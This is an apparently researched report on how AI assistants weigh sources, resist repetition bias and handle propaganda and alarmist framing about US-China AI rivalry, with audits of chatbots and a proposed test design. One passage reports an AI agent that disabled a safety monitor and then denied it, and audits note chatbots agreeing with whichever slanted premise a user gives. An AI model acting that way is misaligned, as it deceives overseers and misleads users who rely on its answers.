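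where R is how closely the page matches the question, T is its age and S is the reliability of its source. The brackets round down, so a page loses one level each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold. Taking the minimum means that a page is only as credible as its weakest point.

An early 2023 newspaper article about chip controls would now rank low under a one-year threshold, even if it closely matched the query and came from a good newspaper. That is right for a question about current rules, but China's 2017 plan would also rank low, although it is still the primary source for the 2030 goal. A system for geopolitics would have to apply the age penalty to news and commentary but not to the documents they describe.

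Pan and colleagues tested the labels on 480 news quiz questions with four options each. In the hardest version, three-quarters of the articles given to the model were fakes written by other language models. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Plain articles | Articles reordered by relevance | Articles with labels | Labels, after training to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18% | 27% | 21% | 44% |
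| LLaMA-2 13B | 20% | 31% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 37% | 32% | 61% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 43% | 41% | Not trained |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 43% | 31% | 28% | Not trained |

With plain articles, most of the models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Labels alone helped four of these five and hurt the largest. Training helped much more. To train the models, the researchers collected about 15,000 examples with labelled documents and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that led from the credible documents to the known answer.

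The credibility training itself accounted for only about 6 points of the improvement, since a copy of LLaMA-2 7B trained on similar questions without labels or explanations scored 38% when it later received labelled articles. The test was also easier than real search, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and rated their sources accordingly, and no search engine has that information. Even with such labels, the best model got almost four in ten questions wrong.

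The paper also argues for labeling doubtful pages instead of discarding them, since a mistaken rating would otherwise remove useful information. Its trained 7B model did better with every page than untrained models did with the low-rated ones removed. Part of that advantage must come from the training, but the argument is sound. The model also can't correct a false headline that the system has hidden from it.

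### Weights that a system sets or learns

Later systems scored sources for reliability. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) calculates the scores by comparing sources with each other, so nobody has to check facts by hand. The system first gives every source equal weight and looks for answers to the same set of factual questions in each one. It treats the most common answer to each question as correct, then scores each source by how often it gave that answer. Sources with higher scores count for more in the next round, and the process repeats until the scores settle.

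One of their examples is the question of when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. A majority vote would have picked 2018, but the system had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so it correctly picked 2017.

With 1,000 sources, querying each one separately took 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini and cost about 10 cents per question. When the system instead started with the most reliable source and worked down, stopping after four relevant answers, it needed about nine calls and cost less than a tenth of a cent per question. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 76.8%.

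The method has a serious weakness for news about AI rivalry, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Sites that copy the same false story agree with each other, so their scores could rise while the score of the one outlet that checked it falls. A system would need to group pages by origin before measuring agreement.

A developer can also set the weights by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

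score = similarity × weight

Peer-reviewed work had a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated pages 0.30. Multiplying weight by similarity gives a government page with a similarity of 0.5 a score of 0.45, so it ranks above a blog with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 0.40.

In a test with ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them deliberately misleading, the share of relevant pages among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. That measures whether the pages were on topic, not whether they were true. The number of misleading pages among the 50 results fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose on two of the questions. Misleading pages falsely labeled as a better type of source were harder to move down the rankings.

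The weights suit health topics better than geopolitics. In AI rivalry, "government" covers CAISI, the US Commerce Department and China's top planning body, so weighting them all at 0.90 would favour the two rivals' own accounts of their rivalry. A developer could instead weight a government's record of its own laws highly and its account of a rival's plans lower.

### Training a model to disregard copies

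Prompts and labels leave the model's own habits in place. Schuster and colleagues also tried to change the habit itself, with a method that engineers call distillation. (This is the same technique as in the dispute over Chinese developers, except that here the model learns from an earlier version of itself.)

They froze the original model and trained a copy of it. The original saw two conflicting tables, each once. The copy saw the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and had to give the same probabilities as the original in both cases. The training minimised

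0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's. Suppose the original gives answer A 60%, but the copy gives it only 30% after seeing B's table twice. Then

D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19

and the penalty disappears once the copy also gives A 60%. The first term stops the copy from reducing the penalty by forgetting how it normally ranks sources.

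The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, on 1,500 examples with newspapers and named people as sources. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card. They then tested the copy on examples with government agencies and social media users as sources, which it had not seen in training, and added the credibility instruction to its prompt.

| Comparison | Measure | Original | Trained copy with prompt |
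|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Shift caused by repetition | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Government against no source | Preference for government without repetition | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | Shift caused by repetition | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Government against social media | Preference for government without repetition | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

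The paper's main figures come from the first two rows. The remedy cut repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. An earlier version of the paper gave 99.8% and 88.8%, and some summary pages still show those numbers. A model that relied on one of those pages would overstate how well the remedy works.

The original model didn't have the credibility instruction in this comparison, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the effect came from training and how much from the prompt. In the last row the preference nearly tripled, so "kept" isn't quite accurate there. The method also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, including its mistakes. A model that gave agencies too much weight would continue to do so, more consistently. The experiment also doesn't test whether the trained copy still gives proper weight to two independent reports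 that use similar words. A developer should check that before using the method on news.

### What OpenAI's published rules ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec have different levels of authority, which determine how easily a user or an app's developer can change them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" as user-level rules, but "Express uncertainty" only as a guideline.

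OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", while guidelines can give way to hints. A user who writes "just tell me who's winning" hasn't explicitly asked for false confidence, but a model could take the impatient tone as a hint to leave out the uncertainty. The rule against lying should still stop it from presenting a guess as a fact. In forecasts about a rival state, though, the uncertainty is part of the answer, so stating it would be safer as a user-level default.

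In the same document, OpenAI pledges that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". The pledge matters here because OpenAI has lobbied the US government with warnings about China, which gives it an interest in how ChatGPT answers questions about the rivalry. But the pledge doesn't cover apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and it rules out only intentional slant in system messages. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document's rules.

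OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the rules as resting on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On contested questions, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

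A user could ask for the best case that China is racing to AGI and get a one-sided essay. That is reasonable as long as the reader knows it is one-sided. The risk is that someone copies the essay to a web page without the request that produced it, and another model retrieves it and uses it as analysis.

General rules such as objectivity don't settle hard cases, like whether seven pages amount to seven reports or whether a government's test deserves more trust than a company's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's approach, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Under either approach, a developer has to test what the model does. OpenAI wrote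 in March that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin reports the same admission in October.

### Experts left out and news that arrives late

A list of trusted outlets favours institutions that are already well known. With the weights Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose, a blog must match the question one and a half times as closely as an established news site to rank equally. Pangea Research, the little-known blog that explained the US intelligence sourcing standard better than an established outlet did, could easily rank below that outlet under these weights. A narrower range of weights would let more specialists rank highly but improve results less. On four of the health questions, the full range raised the share of relevant results from 50% to 80%, while a much narrower range raised it only to 55%.

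Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that an individual is sometimes the better source. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A system that ranked newspapers above individuals would have reversed that judgement. A developer can reduce such errors by exempting pages from the ranking if they link to the documents they discuss, since the system can check those pages regardless of who wrote them. This requires an extra retrieval for each link.

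A system that requires confirmation will also tend to underrate whoever reports something first, which is a problem when alarming news is true. Hwang and colleagues tested their system on 244 posts from an account on X that shares breaking news, checking each post against Google News. The system classified about 80% of the posts correctly, compared with 93% to 95% of the claims by two politicians. It also estimated the account's reliability at 0.66, below the true figure of 0.74. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to a lack of other coverage of such recent events.

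Some true claims will never get a second source. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an AI agent it was running had disabled a safety monitor and later denied doing so. OpenAI was in the best position to know, and the admission didn't help its reputation, so the claim is fairly strong even without outside confirmation. A rule requiring two independent sources would keep the claim out of a model's answers, perhaps permanently. A better rule would let the model report it the same day, attributed to OpenAI, and add any confirmation or correction that appears later.

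## What audits of AI assistants have found

Newsrooms, fact-checkers and universities audit the AI assistants the public uses by asking them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. None of the audits below directly measured alarm about AI rivalry, but they show how assistants handle false stories, misleading questions and weak sources, all of which are common in writing about that rivalry.

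### Falsehoods spread by governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US public radio network ran with NewsGuard in mid-July. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions in English about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

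An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures to challenge the falsehood. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass with one good link and nine bad ones. Including Yandex may have made the search engines look worse, since many of the stories were Russian.

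The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked the stories more than half the time, but let falsehoods go unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's usually failed to. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first point is fair, because a test built on propaganda doesn't measure how often assistants are wrong in ordinary use. The second is less convincing, because an answer can make a false claim look credible long before it gives the useful context. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine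 *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

ChatGPT did much better with a question about a petition calling on Taiwan's president to resign. It gave the user a reason to doubt the reported signature counts by replying that they seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

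Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company, and Google has updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeats the audit will need new questions, because the old ones would partly measure these fixes.

### Unstable answers and slightly wrong questions

An assistant can also answer well one day and badly the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored answers to 22 questions on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as asylum support.

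No chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, and many answers were accurate. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several applied rules from one part of the UK to all of it. One model did not give a coherent answer. These weaknesses would also matter for questions about chip exports, where the rules change often and depend on the chip and the buyer.

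Asking each question only once can miss this kind of inconsistency. A chatbot that gives the right answer on 80% of days will usually pass a one-day test. Its chance of answering correctly on all five days of a five-day test is about 33% (0.8⁵), assuming one day's answer doesn't affect the next.

Small errors in the question can do more damage. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports an audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, who tested six chatbots over two weeks in February. Each day they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by each of six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The best systems answered about 95% correctly.

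Suzgun and Zou then changed one detail, such as who had said something, in some of the North American questions. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time.

These scores look much worse than those in NPR's test, where half the questions also assumed something false. The most likely reason is that NPR used entirely invented stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, while the Stanford team altered details in news that was a few hours old. The answer choices may also have pushed models towards accepting the premise. Errors about AI rivalry tend to resemble the altered details. For example, "Why did DeepSeek say R1 cost $6 million?" contains a real company, model and number, but DeepSeek gave that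 number for V3.

The Stanford audit also helps explain ordinary mistakes. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in another 33% it relied on a page about the same topic with different facts. When it found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, because the chatbots often used an English page instead of the Hindi report. The audit didn't test Chinese, but a search that returns an English column instead of a Chinese tender would cause the same kind of error.

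### Correct facts in a misleading frame

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, compares work by Factiverse, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and NewsGuard. According to the article's summary, chatbots can get facts right while failing on context and judgement. The Factiverse audit supports this most directly.

*Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) describes a test of nine chatbots on conspiracy theories about the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people. Factiverse, a Norwegian company that sells fact-checking software, ran the test with Revontulet, a firm that tracks extremism. They used 104 prompts in Norwegian and 104 in English and collected 5,616 responses, or three per prompt from each chatbot. Two AI models graded every response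 against a criterion written for that prompt.

The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%. They generally stated the basic facts correctly, but several rejected a conspiracy theory and then credited the "legitimate concerns" or "valid grievances" behind it. Vatndal and colleagues call this "reject-then-launder". In an answer about AI rivalry, a model might correctly write that US officials found no evidence of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, then refer to "legitimate fears about Beijing's secret programme".

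The two graders, xAI's Grok and an OpenAI model, disagreed by as much as 17 percentage points, and Grok was more lenient. This disagreement is a reason for caution about using a model to grade tone. Revontulet's staff hand-checked the prompts with the highest failure rates, which would catch wrongly failed answers better than wrongly passed ones.

In ISD's October 2025 audit, *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine. The questions covered five topics, each worded three ways and asked in five languages. Of the 300 responses, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which asked for material to support a fixed opinion. The wording clearly affected the rate, but a request for examples of Ukrainian war crimes will naturally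 turn up more Russian pages, and a chatbot can cite a page without endorsing it.

Jordaan also covers a later ISD study, in which ten chatbots and AI companions held simulated conversations that drifted towards extremism. Their safeguards didn't strengthen much as the prompts became more extreme. The NewsGuard figure she cites is a rate of false claims, so readers can learn little about context from it. Her article is more alarming than one of its sources, the Factiverse study. She writes that the study found that models "lack the basic judgement to determine right from wrong", although the best of them passed 96% of the time.

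### Baselines from 2025 and later repeats

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, still appears often in articles about unreliable chatbots. It reports a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in total. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which directly tested whether the tools could find the original source.

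The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports on a study that asked chatbots to trace 200 excerpts to their original articles. ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28% of the excerpts and completely wrong on 57%, while Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. The chatbots seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article. They invented links and cited republished copies instead of originals, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The study used only excerpts whose originals appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the answers were findable, but the results aren't a fair comparison between chatbots and Google.

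The Next Web says these numbers "have not improved", but it cites newer studies that measured different things. Only a repeat of the Tow test could show whether the tools have become better at finding original articles.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the second study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants gave these answers in May and June 2025 to 30 common questions in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most frequent, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%.

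Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. This made the answers easy to check against their sources, but it also added a task that the assistant could fail. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The report's many examples make its judgements easier to check than the percentages alone would.

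The BBC had run a similar test with slightly different methods in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

One headline from NewsGuard's regular audits shows how a true figure can mislead. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, as EBU notes, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the rate of false claims therefore rose from about 26% (18/69) to 35%. If all their other answers were accurate, the share of questions they answered accurately also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots became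 less reliable when they answered, but much of the increase in the headline rate came from their answering more often.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots, based on ten false claims. Each round uses claims in the news at the time, so any change in the rate between rounds may come partly from the different claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces another round with the same 11 products, but its public page doesn't give a rate.

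### State media and national slant

The largest of these audits by number of prompts, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (May 2026), covers news and current affairs in general. It examined 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts. AI judges scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and source quality, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error.

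On foreign policy questions, 35% of answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Whether such a citation is a fault depends on the claim it supports, which these percentages don't take into account. *People's Daily* is a good source for what China's government wants to say publicly, and an answer about Chinese AI policy might be worse without citing an official outlet. But ChatGPT also cited the paper's website on whether American power is waning, a question in which the Chinese government has an obvious interest.

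Forum AI also tested neutrality with opposite prompts, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever version it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed each claim without endorsing it. An auditor could run the same test with "China is racing to AGI" and its opposite.

Other researchers test for national slant by prompting models in different languages. According to NPR, a recent study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom, which fits the researchers' view that state control of the media affects what models learn. The comparison doesn't establish which answer is more accurate, since the English one could be too harsh.

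Language made little difference in ISD's test. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The two results are compatible, because ISD measured which pages an answer cites, while the other result measures how favourable an answer is. ISD also tested only five languages, and Russian was not one of them.

Audiences in different countries can also get different accounts of the same event. When Canadian journalists asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, it replied that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told Belgian journalists that the main target was the European Union. The EBU says the prompt may have caused the difference, since each broadcaster had asked the assistants to use its own reporting. One answer from each of two different assistants can't establish a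 pattern.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has tested DeepSeek's model on its own benchmark, in which models choose between responses to foreign-policy scenarios. This kind of test can show whether a model favours escalation when it plays a government's adviser, but not whether it exaggerates when a user asks what China's AI plan contains. A model could recommend a blockade in measured language, or recommend talks while describing the other side's routine research budget as a grave threat.

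### Where the audits agree and clash

The headline rates fall between 18% and 45% in several of these audits, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

| Audit | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, July 2026 | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error | About 30% |
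| EBU, mid-2025 | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |

The audits also rank assistants differently. In Forum AI's audit, ChatGPT had errors in 9% of its answers, against 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In the Factiverse audit, two Claude models did best, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 were among the worst. An earlier version of Grok handled the altered details in the Stanford questions best. The audits used different versions and tested different skills, so a claim that one company's assistant is the most reliable should name the test and the version.

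The audits agree more about what makes answers worse. Leading questions did so in the Stanford, ISD and Forum AI tests. How polished an answer looked was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In Forum AI's results, Claude had the best average source quality despite its high error rate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI as saying that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain "buried factual errors", which is consistent with the Tow Center's finding about paid versions.

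### How close they come to measuring alarm

Rejecting a planted falsehood is easier than avoiding exaggerating a claim that is true but weak. A false story about a bombed monastery can be shown to be wrong, and a search may find a fact-check that does so. The hypothetical tender for 2,000 chips contains nothing to debunk. An answer could report the tender accurately, call it "a chilling sign of Beijing's ambitions" and still pass NewsGuard's test, which looks only for false claims.

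NPR's good results may also not carry over to questions about AI rivalry. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Commentary on Chinese AI is plentiful, and almost no one fact-checks its tone.

Some audits caught exaggeration when it led to a factual error. Forum AI marked Grok down for writing that US assessments found no effective Iranian navy or air force still operational, when public reports described Iran's forces as degraded. Forum AI also asked about AI, but grouped those questions with ones on Iran, the economy and elections. It found errors in about a third of the answers in that group and gives no separate figure for AI. For the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, experts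 in 15 countries assessed tone as well as accuracy, but the study's subject is civic life and human rights.

The closest measure is the EBU's category of "editorialization", meaning words that imply a judgement absent from the cited source. The journalists found significant cases in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use their own organisation's reporting. They classed other distortions as missing context. Copilot, asked about bird flu, called a rise in outbreaks among mammals "worrying" without explaining the risk to people. After the Myanmar earthquake, Gemini reported an early US estimate that deaths could exceed 10,000, but left out the probability, which was 35% for between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

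Missing context could also make a danger look smaller. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. But researchers had studied only 29 of those events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. EBU's scores combine answers like this one with alarming ones, and its 6% also includes praise and political opinion, so neither figure measures how often the assistants were alarmist.

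## Designing a test for alarmist framing

The audits mostly leave out alarm. A test that measures it has to hold the evidence fixed, change one thing at a time, and count shifts both toward and away from alarm. The design below is for a team of two or three people. Nobody has run it, and a pilot would probably change some of its numbers.

The team writes 60 questions about AI rivalry and pairs each with its own primary document. Half of the documents are real and half are invented. The model receives the document with the question and doesn't search, so the test measures how the model uses evidence but not how well it finds evidence.

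The team should supply whole documents where it can. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The study covered one model and one publisher, but official reports also tend to put their conclusions first and their caveats later.

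### Three wordings of one question

In part one, the document stays the same and the user's attitude changes. For the invented Chinese tender, the three wordings could be:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | What does this tender show about China's plans for advanced AI? |
| Alarmed | I'm frightened by this tender. What does it show about China's plans for advanced AI? |
| Dismissive | I doubt this tender matters. What does it show about China's plans for advanced AI? |

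Only the opening sentence differs, so all three should get the same account of the evidence. Results are hard to interpret when more than the attitude changes. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) put 52 questions in three tones, making 156 prompts. In one example, the positive version suggests that justice is obviously tougher for minorities, while the negative version calls that claim dubious. A model that answers these differently may be responding to the change in the claim rather than the tone.

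*FramingQA* (2026) puts the slant in the question, in a premise before a neutral question, or in both. It tested nine open models and found that accurate answers to each wording don't guarantee consistent answers across wordings. A test for alarmist framing could add a fourth wording that makes a factual claim, such as "China is secretly building AGI", and analyse it separately.

Strong wording may matter more than mild wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics in US politics and culture, each topic worded five ways. OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The test also scores "user escalation", language that amplifies the stance in the user's prompt, which is close to what part one measures. If "I'm frightened" has no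 effect in the pilot, the team should try stronger wording before concluding that a user's alarm doesn't change the model's answers.

Answers to two differently worded questions can differ even when the wording has no effect, because models also vary when the question stays the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same clinical trial abstracts and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms, such as whether it was safe or dangerous. The paired answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Wording therefore accounted for about 4 points of disagreement and ordinary variation for the other 24.

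The proposed test needs the same baseline, so the team asks every neutral question in two separate batches. Yun and colleagues also compared the names, numbers and citations in each pair of answers, but this comparison barely detected the effect of wording. A program that only checks whether two answers look alike would probably also miss a change in how alarmist they are.

### One document against nine articles

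Part two keeps the neutral question and adds one, three or nine articles to the primary document. The articles are alarmist in half the runs and dismissive in the other half. A team member writes the first article from the document, and the others are rewrites of that article. None of the articles adds evidence to the document, so an ideal model would give the same answer with nine articles as with none.

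The test articles may drop a qualifier, as real articles do, but may not add a fact. The team records how each article differs from its source. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), a study of how models rewrite slanted news, uses this kind of control. The researchers know the source, its facts and the change they made, so they can score a model's output against that change.

The team could keep the articles equally strong by using a scale from *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), which sorted 63,926 Chinese news headlines into five levels, from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. Only 15.5% of technology headlines were in the top two levels, so nine articles written at those levels are a stress test rather than a typical set of search results.

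Zhou and Zhang also wrote different headlines for the same events and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with an objective headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Supplying the article's text reduced the bias by 54% to 80%. A model in part two always has the primary document, so its shifts may be closer to the smaller bias that remained.

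Adding articles can also change a model's answer just by making the prompt longer. Comparing nine alarmist articles with nine dismissive ones of the same length mostly controls for this.

### Swapping the countries

In part three, an American institute advertises for the 2,000 chips, and the question is about America's plans. The team also has to change the place names, agencies and currency so that the document doesn't contradict itself, but everything else stays the same.

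*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh et al., 2025) swapped country labels in accounts of historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The swap sometimes increased a model's bias, but sometimes the model noticed an inconsistency. A model would probably also notice if China's 2017 AI plan were attributed to the United States, so part three uses only the 30 invented documents.

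An answer can reasonably change after the swap, because 2,000 chips could mean more in one country than in the other, given what else a reader knows about each. The questions in this part should therefore be ones the document answers by itself, such as what the institute wants the chips for. Someone should also read the pairs with the largest gaps before attributing those gaps to bias.

The nationality of a statement's author can change how much a model agrees with it, so the grader may be biased too. Before grading, a program replaces the countries' names with "Country A" and "Country B" and removes other obvious clues to their identity.

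### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Answer's alarm score minus the primary document's | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| Change in stated probability | Average with alarmed wording minus average with neutral wording | 55% − 40% = 15 points |
| Qualifiers kept | Share of the document's important qualifiers that the answer includes | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| Claims without support | Share of the answer's factual claims that the document doesn't support | 2 of 10 = 20% |
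| Citations reaching the origin | Share of the answer's citations that go to the primary document | 1 of 5 = 20% |

Amplification is the main measure. Two team members agree on a plain summary of each document, and the graders score that summary rather than the original text. A tender is written in dry language whatever it contains, so comparing its prose directly with a chatbot's would be unfair. In part one, the document's score cancels out when the team compares two wordings, so an error in that score can't be mistaken for an effect of wording.

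For the second measure, the team asks for the probability of a defined event, such as the institute having the chips within a year. The team sends this request in a follow-up message so that it can't influence the wording of the original answer. The team can use this measure without waiting for the outcome, which a Brier score requires. It should report odds as well as percentage points, because a move from 1% to 4% is only three points but makes the event sound four times as likely.

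The tender has four important qualifiers: it is a request, the chips are for rent, the rental lasts two years, and part of the work is weather forecasting. For documents that state uncertain findings, *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist of six questions, including whether a summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents speculation as established fact.

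Language models are known to drop qualifiers when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 100 medical articles with summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times those for the original article. If 20% of the articles had such conclusions, for example, about 63% of the summaries would. Summaries by human writers didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The models are old, but the result shows that the measure can detect a real fault.

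To find unsupported claims, the grader splits the answer into single statements and checks each against the primary document. In part two, a derivative article doesn't count as support for claims missing from that document. Only part two can measure citations, because the other parts offer no alternative source to cite.

### A five-point scoring guide

The alarm score measures how much threat, urgency and certainty a text conveys, whether or not the evidence justifies them. The sample answers below are all about the tender, whose plain summary scores 2.

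| Score | What the text conveys | Sample answer | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worth attention | "This is a weather computer. It has nothing to do with advanced AI." | −1 |
| 2 | A development of limited or unclear importance | "A public institute has advertised to rent 2,000 chips for two years, for weather forecasting and research on general AI. The tender doesn't show that anyone has supplied them." | 0 |
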